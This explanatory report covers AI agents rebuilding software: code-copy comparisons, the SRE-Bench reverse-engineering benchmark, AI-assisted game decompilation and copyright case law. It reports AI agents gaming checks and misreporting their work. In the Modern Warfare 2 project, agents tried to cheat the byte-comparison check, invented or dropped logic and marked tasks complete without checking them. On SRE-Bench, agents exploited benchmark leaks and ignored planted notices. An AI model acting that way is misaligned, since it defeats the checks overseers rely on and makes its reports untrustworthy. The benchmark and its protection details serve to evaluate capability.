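A customer who relies on a copy will eventually need someone to repair it or check it for security flaws, so it matters how the models' code differs from the originals. Yang and colleagues compared the two, using only the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests. The median copy had 3 files and 1,173 lines, compared with 15 files and 3,068 lines for the original. For the four models examined in detail, copies had between 10% and 29% as many functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) as the originals, and the average function was up to 1.62 times as long.

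How the models work helps explain this. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed an existing file. Sonnet 4.6 worked more gradually, but its largest edit still typically produced 44% of the finished code.

Some of the difference in length has ordinary causes. Python usually needs fewer lines than C or Rust for the same job, and a copy that fails a quarter of the tests may be short because it lacks features. The agents also had no reason to organise their code for a human reader, since the tests measured only behaviour. Instructing them to divide the program into well-separated parts might produce tidier copies.

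Without such an instruction, the copies are likely to be hard to maintain. When one long function reads the input, does the calculation and prints the result, a programmer who changes one of these jobs can easily disrupt the others. Security reviewers, who usually want to concentrate on the code that handles untrusted input, also find it harder to isolate that code. But a shorter program gives them less to read, and a Python copy of a C program avoids many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in C.

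Repairs to the original will not carry over easily either. When the developers of an open-source program fix a security flaw, they publish the changed lines, and anyone with a copy of the code can apply them. A rebuilt program has different files and functions, so those changes cannot be applied to it. Its owner has to work out whether it has the same flaw and, if so, write a separate fix.

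## SRE-Bench: working out a program's logic from its compiled code

SRE-Bench, a benchmark led by Columbia University, measures how well agents can work out a program's logic from its compiled file. ProgramBench lets agents run the reference program but not read this file. Someone who has bought a program can do both, because the file is on their own disk. Attackers often target software whose vendors do not release the source code. According to *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, such software accounts for 46.5% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

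### How people and agents read a binary

A disassembler translates a binary's bytes back into the processor's instructions, such as "compare these two numbers" or "jump to this address if they are equal". The list is long because one line of source code can become a dozen instructions. A decompiler turns the list into something like source code, with placeholder names. Some binaries still contain a table of the original function and variable names, called symbols, but companies often strip these out before selling a program.

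Suppose the invented tool `redate` stores each date as an eight-digit number, with the year first. A decompiler might show its 1752 rule like this:

```
if (0x10b5906 < iVar3 && iVar3 < 0x10b5912) return 0;
```

The line is exact, but its purpose isn't obvious. Its two constants are the decimal numbers 17520902 and 17520914, written in base 16. A reader has to convert them to decimal, notice that they look like dates, and connect them with Britain's change of calendar. A language model can make these connections because its training text covers both programming habits and the history of calendars. An agent can then test the guess by running `redate` on 5 September 1752.

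Real programs have too many functions to study one by one, so much of the work is finding the few that matter. Popular AI (2026), in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries*, describes agents that trace which functions call which, infer how a program arranges its data, compare versions and test theories. Access to tools doesn't explain why some agents do better than others. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the benchmark's leaderboard page, notes that every agent had the same professional toolkit and nearly all used a disassembler and decompiler, whatever their score.

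### Nineteen private programs

Experts spent more than 5,000 hours building SRE-Bench. They wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 16,900 lines, which is close to the size of gotree. The programs are in C, C++, Rust and Go, and no two share source code. They fall into five groups, each with its own kind of task:

- **Network protocols.** The agent gets a client program and a few incomplete recordings of its traffic. It has to write its own client, and a live server measures how far that client gets through the encrypted protocol.
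- **Games.** Each game is a 20-floor dungeon crawler with six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play. The agent submits a list of moves, and a checker replays them to see which behaviours they trigger.
- **File formats.** The agent gets a program that compresses files but cannot decompress them. It has to write the missing half and recover six archives exactly.
- **Malware.** A harmless imitation of malware alters an isolated test system. The agent has to write a tool that undoes the damage without touching the user's own data.
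- **Firmware.** This is the built-in software of a fictional locked chip. The agent has to take control of the chip, which an emulator imitates, through its interface.

SRE-Bench has 262 binaries, produced by compiling its programs with different settings. Each has six tasks, making 1,572 in all, and a binary counts as solved only if the agent completes all six. Automatic graders check what the agent's work does, so nobody has to judge whether a written explanation is good enough. The agent gets no score while it works.

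The developers also had agents look for ways to cheat. In an early version of a game, the name of a hidden behaviour was still readable in the file, and an agent found the trigger by searching the file's text. Deleting everything was a possible shortcut in the malware tasks, so the graders now give no credit to a tool that damages files the user had before the infection.

### Making a binary harder to read

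Companies often add protections that leave a program's behaviour unchanged but make its code harder to study. Half of the binaries outside the firmware group have such protections, built from 44 techniques that the developers implemented themselves. Some techniques keep the code encrypted and decrypt small parts only when the program needs them. Others replace ordinary instructions with a private instruction set or change readable text to mislead analysts.

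A debugger is a tool for watching a program as it runs. Many programs check whether one is attached and stop if they find one. An analyst can often remove such a check by changing a single instruction. SRE-Bench's protections instead use the result of the check as part of the decryption key. If a debugger is present, the key is wrong and the code decrypts to nonsense, with no error message to identify which defence was triggered.

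The developers aim to make analysis slow and expensive, and don't claim that any of this is unbreakable. A processor can only run instructions that it has decrypted, so an analyst who fully controls the machine can eventually see them.

The developers also tried planting notices to ask AI agents to decline the work. Capable models recognised at once that the notices had no effect on the program. In one set-up, a notice even helped an agent find the protected code.

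### Scores with public safeguards and limits

The developers first tested the public versions of eight models, with the AI companies' safeguards switched on and a limit of 500 steps and six hours per binary. Some runs produced nothing to grade, usually because the model refused or reached its text limit. The developers leave these runs out of their percentages, but in the table they count as failures, which is closer to what a customer would experience.

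| Model | Binaries with a gradable run | Solved | Share of all 262 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 | 56.9% | $13.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 | 30.5% | $42.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 | 22.9% | $34.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 | 12.2% | $23.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 10 | 3.8% | $17.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 262 | 2 | 0.8% | $0.50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 2 | 0.8% | $13.50 |
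| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0 | 0% | $26.60 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 82.3% of the binaries it did not refuse or abandon. That figure probably overstates the model's ability, because none of its runs on games could be counted, and games later proved to be its weakest group.

Agents and human analysts struggle with different things. Human analysts find it hard to work with optimised code, which the compiler has rearranged for speed, and with static linking, which copies library code into the same file as the program's own code. Neither made much difference to the four strongest models. Stripping the symbols reduced the four weakest models' scores by between 50% and 71%. Columbia DAPLab's project page suggests, from early results, that agents match patterns more than they reason about what code means. That may be true of the weaker models, but GPT-6 Astra scored the same with and without symbols, so it evidently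 does not depend on the names they provide.

### Scores without safeguards or limits

The figures that attracted most attention come from tests inside OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff are among the paper's co-authors. The tests ran without cybersecurity safeguards or a budget cap, and each model got four attempts at every binary. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, confirms that Astra solved 88.0% on a single attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are percentages of binaries for which the model completed all six tasks, although the page calls them percentages of "tasks".

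The paper gives almost identical figures and adds three models. The last two columns compare success on a single attempt with and without protections, leaving out firmware. The protected figures are averages over eight combinations of protections.

| Model | One attempt | Within four | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 88.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% | 85.2% | 78.1% |
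| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 56.8% | 72.5% | 63.9% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% | 63.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% | 53.9% | 51.8% |

OpenAI's page also lists 12.5% for Claude Opus 5 beside Astra's 88.0%, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The 12.5% comes from the public tests, with their safeguards and limits. Astra scored 82.3% on those tests, so the gap is still very large.

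Performance depends heavily on how much a model reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% of binaries on one attempt at its medium reasoning setting and 55.8% at its maximum. Astra reached 52.3% at its lowest setting, while writing less than a tenth as much text as Sol did at its maximum. OpenAI announced newer models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in November 2026, but SRE-Bench has little room to show further progress within four attempts because the original Astra left only two binaries unsolved.

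Protection had much less effect in the internal tests than in the public ones. In the public tests, Claude Fable 5.1 completed an average of 5.33 out of six tasks on unprotected binaries, but only 0.32 on protected ones compiled with the same settings. In the internal tests, the score of Mythos 5.1, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards, fell by only about two percentage points with protection. The most likely explanation is that protection makes the work longer, and longer attempts failed in the public tests because they hit the limits. Safeguards and different agent software may also have contributed. An attacker with enough money and a model without safeguards would not face these limits. Even in the public tests, Astra's cost per completed task rose only from $2.15 to $3.18.

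### Failures cluster on particular binaries

If every attempt had the same chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in four would be

$$1-(1-0.880)^4 \approx 0.9998 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-(1-0.559)^4 \approx 0.962$$

for Astra and Sol respectively. The actual figures are 99.2% and 68.7%. For Sol, independence would leave about 10 of the 262 binaries unsolved after four attempts, but the real number was 82. Trying again helps much less than the single-attempt score suggests, because Sol fails repeatedly on the same binaries.

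Sol solved every network protocol and file format binary at least once. Of the 82 binaries it never solved, 48 were games, 33 were malware and one was firmware. Astra's failures also cluster, though less severely. It solved 191 binaries on all four attempts and 13 on only one. If its failures were independent, those counts would be about 157 and about two. Games accounted for 81 of its 126 failed attempts, and both binaries it never solved were games.

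Some failures on malware came from misunderstanding the task rather than the binary. When the testers added one sentence to explain how the graders judged the cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5's overall single-attempt score rose from 76.3% to 82.1%.

Repeated attempts also help only if someone can tell which one worked. On 69 binaries, Astra produced both correct and incorrect solutions, and only the private grader's results showed which were correct. A person who wants to open a proprietary file can easily check whether the new decompressor produces a readable document. It is much harder to be sure that a cleanup tool has removed every trace of an infection, so defenders may benefit less from repeated attempts than the four-attempt score suggests.

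### What privacy adds

Because its programs are private, SRE-Bench avoids the doubts about memorisation that affect MirrorCode and ProgramBench. The developers tested whether this was worth the effort by giving two models three compression programs, each compiled in eight ways:

| Program | GPT-5.6 Sol solved | GPT-5.5 solved | Cost per binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small private program, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90 to $1.60 |
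| Public program with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19 to $2.78 |
| Full-size private program | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 to $31.45 |

The public program is a variant of gzip, a widely used compression tool. The developers conclude that the models recognised it and could skip most of the analysis. This counts against Vetto's view that having seen a program's code may be little help in rebuilding it, although recognising a design is easier than reproducing all of its code. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory, however, because the full-size private program also combines six compression methods with error correction and is probably harder to understand than gzip. A fairer comparison would need a private program of gzip's complexity.

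One drawback of keeping the tasks private is that outsiders cannot inspect them and have to ask the developers to run tests. Testing a commercial model also sends parts of the binaries to the company that runs it, so the programs stay unfamiliar to later models only if the company does not train on that data.

### From SRE-Bench to commercial software

Astra's score shows that an agent can answer hard questions about a medium-sized program it has never seen, even when the program is optimised and protected. The score is weaker evidence about large commercial products, which can have hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of code. The developers acknowledge this limit and say the cost of writing private programs grows substantially with their size.

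The 262 binaries also come from only 19 programs in five groups. The games, for instance, behave identically in all four languages. An agent that is good at one of these designs will probably do well on dozens of binaries. The developers made their own protections, borrowing ideas from commercial products. They describe these protections as an early version that works only on Linux, so the results may not carry over to a mature commercial protection system.

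An agent can solve a binary without understanding all of it. For example, it can find a game's six hidden behaviours and learn little about the shops and quests. Rebuilding the whole game would mean recovering those too. Byte-exact reconstruction, the strictest form of that work, is a separate problem.

Commercial software may be easier in one respect. Many products contain open-source libraries, which an agent can recognise, as the models apparently recognised gzip. That leaves less unfamiliar code to study. SRE-Bench's compression programs contain no outside compression code.

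Examples from real products are starting to appear. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for the messaging program Slack, Apple's file manager Finder, and a backdoor from the hacking group Turla, working from the shipped binaries and the vendors' documentation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the model finding a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device by reverse-engineering one of its system components. These cases show that agents can get useful results from real products, but a few successes don't provide a failure rate to compare with SRE-Bench's.

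The drop in the effort needed for reverse engineering may matter as much as the scores. In the public tests, Astra averaged 18 minutes per binary. Grimmelmann (2026), in *Cheap AI-Assisted Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do*, points out that the law generally allows reverse engineering but relies on its difficulty to separate legitimate study from copying and theft.

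## The decompilation of video games

Fans of old video games reconstructed programs byte for byte long before AI agents could help. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, lists several motives. Speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible, search the code for glitches they can use. Other fans want to modify a game or move it to a new machine, archivists want to recreate code that may be lost, and some people enjoy the puzzle. Reconstructing a moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years.

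### How a byte-for-byte match works

Two pieces of source code can do the same job and still compile to different bytes. A programmer could write the century rule in `redate` in either of these ways:

```
if (year < 69) year += 2000; else year += 1900;
year += 1900; if (year < 1969) year += 100;
```

Both lines give the same answer for every two-digit year, so no user could tell them apart. But a simple compiler turns them into different instructions, and in a matching decompilation only the line that reproduces the original bytes counts. Even the order of the instructions and the choice of registers (the processor's small storage slots) must be the same, according to a description Willison quotes. The new code therefore has to go through the original developers' compiler with the same settings.

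An agent works on one function at a time. It reads the original instructions, writes C code that seems to do the same thing, and compiles it. A comparison tool lists the instructions that differ, and the agent revises the code until none do. The supervising program can therefore be very simple. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis describes a short script that gives Claude one function after another and logs each attempt. If Claude reaches its usage limit, the script retries every few minutes.

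The comparison doesn't test whether the code is easy to understand. It cannot detect a misleading function name, because names don't affect the instructions. An agent could also paste the original machine instructions into the C file, which would match perfectly but make the program no easier to understand. According to the description Willison quotes, the code should be something a programmer of the period might plausibly have written, and a person still has to judge that.

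### Static recompilation and lookalikes

Static recompilation gets a game running on a new machine without anyone needing to understand its code. A tool such as N64Recomp mechanically translates the game's machine instructions into C. An instruction that adds 4 to register 8 becomes something like `r8 = r8 + 4;`, and a modern compiler turns millions of such lines into a PC program. The C is hardly easier to read than the original instructions, but the method is fast, and TechSpot notes that one tool can now be used to port games from a console's whole library.

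Basic ports of this kind can leave some room for new features, but changes are much harder to make without readable source code. Ernicke's *Mission erfüllt* describes an unfinished recompilation of the shooter GoldenEye 007 whose to-do list includes modern two-stick controls. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) therefore overstates the limitation when it describes such ports as leaving no room for new features.

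A lookalike only has to look and play like the original, so its maker can write all the code from scratch without opening the binary. An agent making one has no exact test of success, so someone has to play both games and decide whether they are close enough.

### GoldenEye, Melee and Halo

Several well-known projects reached milestones in August and September 2026, and AI's share of the work varied a lot. AI may have done very little of the work on GoldenEye 007, a Nintendo 64 game from 1997, as Ernicke mentions no use of it. A developer known as KholdFuzion started the project in November 2016 and led it for nearly ten years, and Ernicke reports that all 208 files were complete by 18 August. The finished code can rebuild the American, Japanese and European versions of the game, but it doesn't include the game's data, which users have to extract from their own copies.

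AI contributed to the decompilation of Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game for Nintendo's GameCube. Volunteers started the project in July 2020, according to PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код культового файтинга Super Smash Bros. Melee полностью декомпилировали*. Their code now compiles to an exact copy of the game's main program file. *Super Smash Bros. Melee est entièrement décompilé* credits OpenAI's Astra with some of the work. Astra is a 2026 model, so it can only have been used near the end of the six-year effort.

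*Forget emulation* (Simons, 2026) reported the completion of the Melee decompilation on 8 September. Six days later, Simons's *Super Smash Bros Melee now has a PC port* described a version for Windows and Linux that another developer had built on the volunteers' code. An Android version existed but did not work yet.

TechSpot also counts Halo: Combat Evolved among the recent milestones. It says that volunteers spent five or six years on many of these games and that AI is largely finishing the last part of the work, where such projects used to stall. How far this applies to Halo is unclear.

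Outsiders often cannot tell which parts of a project are human work and which are AI work. Gaming Reinvented's *Super Mario Galaxy 100% Decompiled* (2026) announced another completed decompilation on 28 September, then added a note that the PC port was entirely human work but the decompilation might not be.

### Snowboard Kids in 84 days

A less famous game gives better evidence of how much agents speed up the work. Lewis (2026), in *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days*, describes matching every function of the racing game Snowboard Kids. Its sequel, which Lewis had decompiled first, took 596 days. The sequel has more functions, so the rate per day is a fairer comparison than the total time:

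| Game | Who did the work | Functions | Days | Functions per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowboard Kids 2 | Lewis and others, with agents joining later | 2,995 | 596 | 5 |
| Snowboard Kids | Lewis and agents, with help from experts | 2,145 | 84 | 26 |
| Pilotwings 64 | a team of people | about 1,800 | 74 | 24 |

By this measure the second project went about five times as fast as the first. The speedup wasn't due only to agents, since Lewis had gained nearly two years of practice in between. Lewis also points out that the people who decompiled Pilotwings 64 worked just as quickly. But few teams have that much skill and free time, whereas anyone who can pay for agents can use them.

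Agents did especially well on Nintendo's standard library code, which is available online. The main difficulty was getting them to start from the existing code instead of working it out again. They also kept a shared file of the original compiler's quirks, so that a discovery about one function could help with others.

That compiler, IDO, caused most of the trouble. It was a closed commercial product, and a tiny change in the C code can alter its output in many places. Agents could usually work out what a function did and write code that nearly matched. A tool called a permuter then tried small variations until one matched, but this failed if the structure of the code was wrong. Experts from the decompilation community helped with about 4.8% of the matching commits (saved sets of changes). Lewis writes of the main helpers that "no amount of AI would have been able to replace them".

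The experts' share could shrink quickly. In an earlier post, *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis thought that leaving matching decompilation to agents was still a long way off. Willison later reported that switching to Claude Opus 4.5 had greatly sped up the work on the sequel.

### Modern Warfare 2 and its 17 agents

Agents did far more of the work when Heumann and several other enthusiasts decompiled Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, a 2009 PC shooter, over three months. The group began with three agents writing code and a fourth reviewing it. After a month, the agents had covered about 80% of the game, and it started up and loaded its maps.

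The visible progress was misleading. The agents had misread the original, invented some logic and removed other logic that they considered unnecessary. They had also replaced simple reads of the game's settings with a far slower lookup. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that when the team added its automatic check, a comparison with the original bytes, the agents at first tried to cheat it. By October the rebuilt code contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original exactly.

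So about 16% of the functions were present but did not match. They may still behave correctly, but no equally strict check confirms this. *Activision And Bethesda Crackdown On GenAI MW2 And Fallout Projects* (Gach, 2026) reports that Heumann announced on 30 September that 17 agents were at work and that the game was fully playable. Playability is weaker evidence of accuracy than a match, because the game also ran in the first month, when much of its code was wrong.

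Agents that can work alone for hours still need managing on projects that last months. Heumann's agents sometimes left functions unfinished, marked tasks as complete without checking them, or waited idly for test results that would have reached them anyway. The team wrote a document of goals and rules, and a timer prompted the agents to reread it every hour. The team also set the software to summarise each agent's earlier work when its context window was 42% full instead of 90%. Losing details did little harm, because an agent rarely needs a function again once it has finished with it.

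Heumann estimates that the project used 600 to 700 billion tokens. That would cost about €1,200 with subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them. A hobbyist could afford a project of this size at the subscription price, but only as long as AI companies keep selling heavy use so cheaply.

One original aim was to fix security flaws in the old game, but the team later put improvements aside to concentrate on accuracy. Readable source code would let players repair a game that its publisher no longer updates. It would also help attackers find flaws in the copies that people still play.

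### Why decomp.dev closed its index

Since 2024 many of these projects had shown their progress on decomp.dev, a public index with a percentage bar for each game. On 15 October 2026 its creator, Luke Street, announced that the site was closing. The projects are hosted elsewhere and can continue. Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* reports that decomp.dev will keep its records of existing projects.

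According to Koebler, Street finds recent models much better at following complex directions and writing natural code, and accepts that they can speed up decompilation significantly when people guide them and review the results. Street's complaint is that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken".

Much of the damage comes from what Street calls hostile forks. A fork is a copy of an open-source project that is developed separately, and anyone may make one. Some people have taken unfinished decompilations, completed them with AI and published the result, while contributing little or nothing to the original project. This can go against the wishes of the people who did most of the work. VGC reports that some teams avoid AI for legal or ethical reasons. Others use it but don't want unchecked contributions.

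Street also objects to people who rush out barely working ports while volunteers are still decompiling the game. GamesRadar+'s *Donkey Kong 64 PC recompilation rejects "AI vibe coding"* describes developers who avoid AI hurrying to release a good port before a rival releases a poor one.

Street had meant the progress bars to keep volunteers motivated when every fraction of a percent took real effort. Now some people were spending tokens just to raise the percentage, and Street could no longer tell which projects were mainly human work.

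People who only want the code may see this differently. A matching fork is as accurate as a matching original, whoever made it, and an unfinished project is of limited use for preserving a game. AI can also make discoveries. In *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, gambiconf describes how Claude Code helped decompile about half of a 2001 Game Boy Advance game and found a joke that its developers had hidden in it, which had gone unnoticed for 25 years. People can now also take part by donating AI tokens, as three did for Lewis's project.

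Much of the disagreement is about what decompilation is for. Street says it is mainly research by people who want to understand how a game works. Code that matches but that nobody has read adds little to that understanding, though someone can still study it later. The volunteers may be harder to replace. Lewis needed experts for the functions that agents could not match, and those experts learned their skills on the kind of slow, shared project that Street fears is disappearing.

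### Takedowns and clones

Activision, which publishes Call of Duty, acted soon after Heumann's announcement. Gach reports that the footage in Heumann's post on X was removed because of a copyright complaint, and that a site said to host the code became unreachable. Heumann also took down two blog posts and blamed "corporate America". Later in October, Loupia (2026) reported in *Activision fait retirer des versions IA de Call of Duty* that Activision had used a takedown request to remove two free browser versions of Call of Duty: Black Ops, which a developer had made with AI agents as non-commercial hobby projects.

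Publishers have also objected to lookalikes. The maker of Fallout: New York used Claude to generate a new game in the style of the Fallout series, reportedly without any texture or sound files. The project ended within days, after what its maker described as a cease-and-desist letter from Bethesda, the series' publisher. Microsoft owns both Bethesda and Activision.

These actions targeted individual hobbyists. Gach notes that some Hollywood studios have sued AI companies, but the big game publishers had not yet done so. No similar action appears to have been reported against the GoldenEye or Melee decompilations. VGC calls fan decompilations technically legal because they contain no leaked material or copyrighted assets and players supply their own copy of the game, but their legality depends largely on how courts treat copying code to study it. The games' age may also make legal action less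 likely, since a publisher has less to lose from a copy of a game for a console it stopped selling long ago.

Small developers have more to lose than large ones, and they have fewer lawyers. They told 404 Media, the outlet that published Koebler's article, that people regularly use AI to clone their games, using a method the cloners call "clean room". A crude imitation can take only a few hours. Keeping the source code secret doesn't protect these developers, because anyone who plays the game can see what to copy.

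## Court rulings on copying what a program does

The "clean room" that game cloners now invoke goes back to the first rivals of the IBM PC. IBM launched the machine in August 1981 and built most of it from parts anyone could buy. The main exception was the BIOS, a small program on a chip that starts the computer and passes requests from other software to the keyboard, screen and disks. Many PC programs depended on exactly how the BIOS behaved, so a rival machine could run them only if its own BIOS behaved the same way.

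IBM printed the complete source code of its BIOS in a technical manual. This made the BIOS easy to study but risky to imitate, since a programmer who had read the manual might reproduce IBM's code, on purpose or from memory. The risk grew in 1983 with *Apple v. Franklin*. Franklin had copied Apple's operating system into its own computers, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that copyright covers operating systems even when they are stored on a chip.

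Columbia Data Products sold an IBM-compatible machine with an independently written BIOS in 1982, and Compaq soon followed. In 1984 Phoenix Technologies began licensing a compatible BIOS to any manufacturer that wanted one. Phoenix's engineers studied IBM's code and wrote a specification of what it did, including what a program had to supply with each request and what it got back. A programmer who had never seen IBM's code then wrote a new BIOS from the specification. Phoenix reportedly chose someone who had worked with a different company's processors, which made accidental copying even less plausible. It also reportedly kept records of what the engineers and the programmer told each other.

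In 1984, IBM sued Corona Data Systems and Eagle Computer for copying its BIOS. Both companies settled and agreed to stop.

The specification is the weak point of the method. For `redate`, the first team may write that two-digit years up to 68 belong to the 2000s. If it also lists the original's functions in order, the second team will reproduce the program's structure without having seen it.

### Clean rooms as evidence

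Copyright infringement requires copying, so a programmer who independently writes the same lines as someone else does not infringe. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts usually infer it from the defendant's access to the original and the similarity between the two works. In a clean room, the people who write the new code have no access to the original. This is one way to prove independent creation, but American copyright law does not require it.

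In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), a federal court in California considered Intel's claim that NEC had copied the microcode of its 8086 and 8088 processors. Microcode is the lowest layer of instructions in a chip and controls how it carries out each command. NEC's engineer had studied Intel's microcode before writing NEC's, so it was not a clean-room design. During the lawsuit, NEC had an outside engineer write another version without access to Intel's, and it resembled Intel's in many of the same places. The judge took this as strong evidence that the similarities came from the job the chips had to do, and found no infringement. Intel would have lost anyway, because the judge also held that it had forfeited its copyright through chips sold without the copyright notice the law then required.

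AI makes such evidence much cheaper to produce. A defendant could have agents write ten versions from one specification and show which features appear in all of them. The evidence would be weaker if the model had been trained on the original. This problem was central to the later dispute over chardet, an open-source library.

A clean room is no defence against a patent, which covers an invention even if someone else arrives at it independently. It also does not excuse the first team for breaking a licence in order to study the original program.

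### Separating function from expression

The American Copyright Act excludes ideas, processes, systems and methods of operation from protection. Courts therefore have to separate a program's function, which anyone may copy, from the way its programmers expressed it. This is hard because almost every line of code serves a function.

The most influential method comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 decision of the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York. Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, let the program run on different operating systems. A programmer who left the company for Altai took ADAPTER's source code with him, and about 30% of an Altai product came from it. Altai's management learned of this only when Computer Associates sued. Altai then locked away the copied code, excluded the programmer, and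 had eight others rewrite the affected parts from a description of the services those parts had to provide. The rewrite took about six months.

Altai paid $364,444 for the first version, but the second did not infringe. To decide this, the court endorsed a test with three steps:

1. **Abstraction.** The judge describes the program at several levels, from its overall purpose down to individual lines.
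2. **Filtration.** At each level the judge removes whatever copyright does not protect, such as elements that efficiency dictates, elements that the hardware or other programs require, and material in the public domain.
3. **Comparison.** The judge compares what is left with the accused program.

In `redate`, a court would filter out the purpose of converting dates, the century rule and the 1752 rule, no matter how hard the rules were for an outsider to find. The arrangement of the code might survive the filter if the programmers could reasonably have arranged it differently. A copy built only from behaviour has little in common with what remains, except by coincidence.

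*Lotus v. Borland* (1995) concerned the part of a program that users see. Borland's spreadsheet offered a mode with the same menus as the market leader, Lotus 1-2-3, which had 469 commands. Borland copied none of the code. It wanted Lotus users to be able to switch without relearning the commands or rewriting their macros, the short scripts that automate repeated work. The First Circuit appeals court ruled that the menu hierarchy was a method of operation, like the buttons on a video recorder, so copyright did not protect it. The Supreme Court split four to four in 1996, which left the ruling in place but set no national precedent.

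This reasoning protects game clones less because so much of a game is pictures and sound. In *Tetris Holding v. Xio* (2012), a New Jersey federal court considered a Tetris clone whose makers had written all the code from scratch and deliberately tried to copy only the rules. The court agreed that the rules were free to copy, but held that the clone infringed because its pieces and playing field looked almost identical to the original's. Small developers whose games are cloned with AI may therefore have a claim if the copy takes the game's look as well as its idea.

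### Copying code in order to study it

Disassembling or decompiling a binary involves copying it, because the tool makes new versions of the code. American courts have judged such copying under fair use, a defence that allows some uses of protected works without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user took, and the effect on the original's market. A "transformative" use, one with a new purpose or character, counts in the user's favour.

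In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. Its engineers bought a console and three game cartridges, disassembled the games and looked for what they had in common. They wrote a manual describing what the console required, which Accolade then used to make its own games. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that the disassembly was fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason to learn how the console worked and no other way to find out. The court reasoned that if copyright barred such disassembly, it would give Sega a monopoly over functional ideas, which only a patent should do.

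*Sony v. Connectix* (2000) extended this to a direct rival. Connectix made software that let people play PlayStation games on a Macintosh. During development, its engineers repeatedly copied Sony's BIOS and ran it on a simulated console. Sony argued that they could have done the work with fewer copies. The same court replied that penalizing the extra copies would reward inefficient engineering. It found the product modestly transformative because it let people play the games on a new platform, and accepted that Sony might lose some console sales to legitimate competition.

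Neither finished product contained the code that its makers had copied for study, apart from a few bytes that Sega's console needed to accept a game. The decisions therefore give only limited support to fans who publish a matching decompilation. The fans may have a legitimate reason to study the binary, but the code they release compiles to the original program byte for byte. Without the publisher's permission, they need another argument for distributing it.

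*Google v. Oracle* (2021) dealt with code that did end up in the finished product. Google wanted programmers who knew the Java language to be able to write for its Android phones. It copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code, which gives each ready-made function its name and states what goes in and what comes out. For a date function, that might be one line:

```
Date parseDate(String text)
```

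In Google v. Oracle, Google had copied declaring code from the Java library, about 0.4% of the library's 2.86 million lines, but had written its own code to perform the functions. The Supreme Court ruled six to two that this was fair use, because Google took only what programmers needed to apply their existing skills on a new platform. The Court assumed, without deciding, that copyright protects declaring code. A company that copies an interface today therefore has a good precedent, but it may still have to defend its own use under each fair-use factor.

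### The European Software Directive

European Union law gives specific permissions instead of a flexible defence. The Software Directive (1991, current version 2009) protects the expression of a program but not the ideas behind it, including those behind its interfaces. Anyone entitled to use a copy may observe, study and test how the program works while running it in permitted ways, and a licence cannot remove this right.

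The right to decompile is much narrower. A licensed user may decompile a program only if this is indispensable for making an independently created program work with it. The information needed must not already be readily available, and the user may decompile only the parts necessary for that purpose. The user may not share the findings except where interoperability requires it, or use them to write a program whose expression is substantially similar. A licence cannot take this right away either.

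Under these rules, the maker of a calendar could decompile the parts of `redate` that exchange data with other programs, if nobody has documented the format. The maker could not decompile the rest to find the 1752 rule. An agent that reads an entire binary because this is quicker than testing would exceed the permission, even if it copied nothing into the final program.

The EU's Court of Justice also held, in *Top System v. Belgium* (2021), that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation. A contract may regulate how the purchaser does this but may not rule it out entirely. The ruling helps customers whose supplier will not repair a fault, but it does not give security researchers a general right to search other companies' binaries. It is uncertain whether a dormant flaw counts as an error under the ruling.

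### SAS against World Programming

SAS Institute, an American company, sells a system for statistical analysis. Its customers write their own scripts in the SAS language and could not easily take them elsewhere. World Programming, a small British company, wrote a rival system that ran the same scripts. It had no access to SAS's source code and did not decompile anything. Its programmers read the manuals and ran a cheap student version, the Learning Edition, to compare results. This was black-box study of the kind that agents now do. The dispute lasted more than ten years:

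| Court | Issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice, 2012 | Whether copyright in a program covers its functions, language and file formats | It does not |
| English courts, 2013 | Whether World Programming infringed copyright or broke a valid licence term | Only by copying parts of the manuals |
| Fourth Circuit, 2017 | Whether it broke the licence and committed fraud | It did, and owed $79.1 million |
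| English High Court, 2018 | Whether SAS could collect that sum in England | It could not |
| Federal Circuit, 2023 | Whether the program infringed American copyright | SAS failed to prove it |

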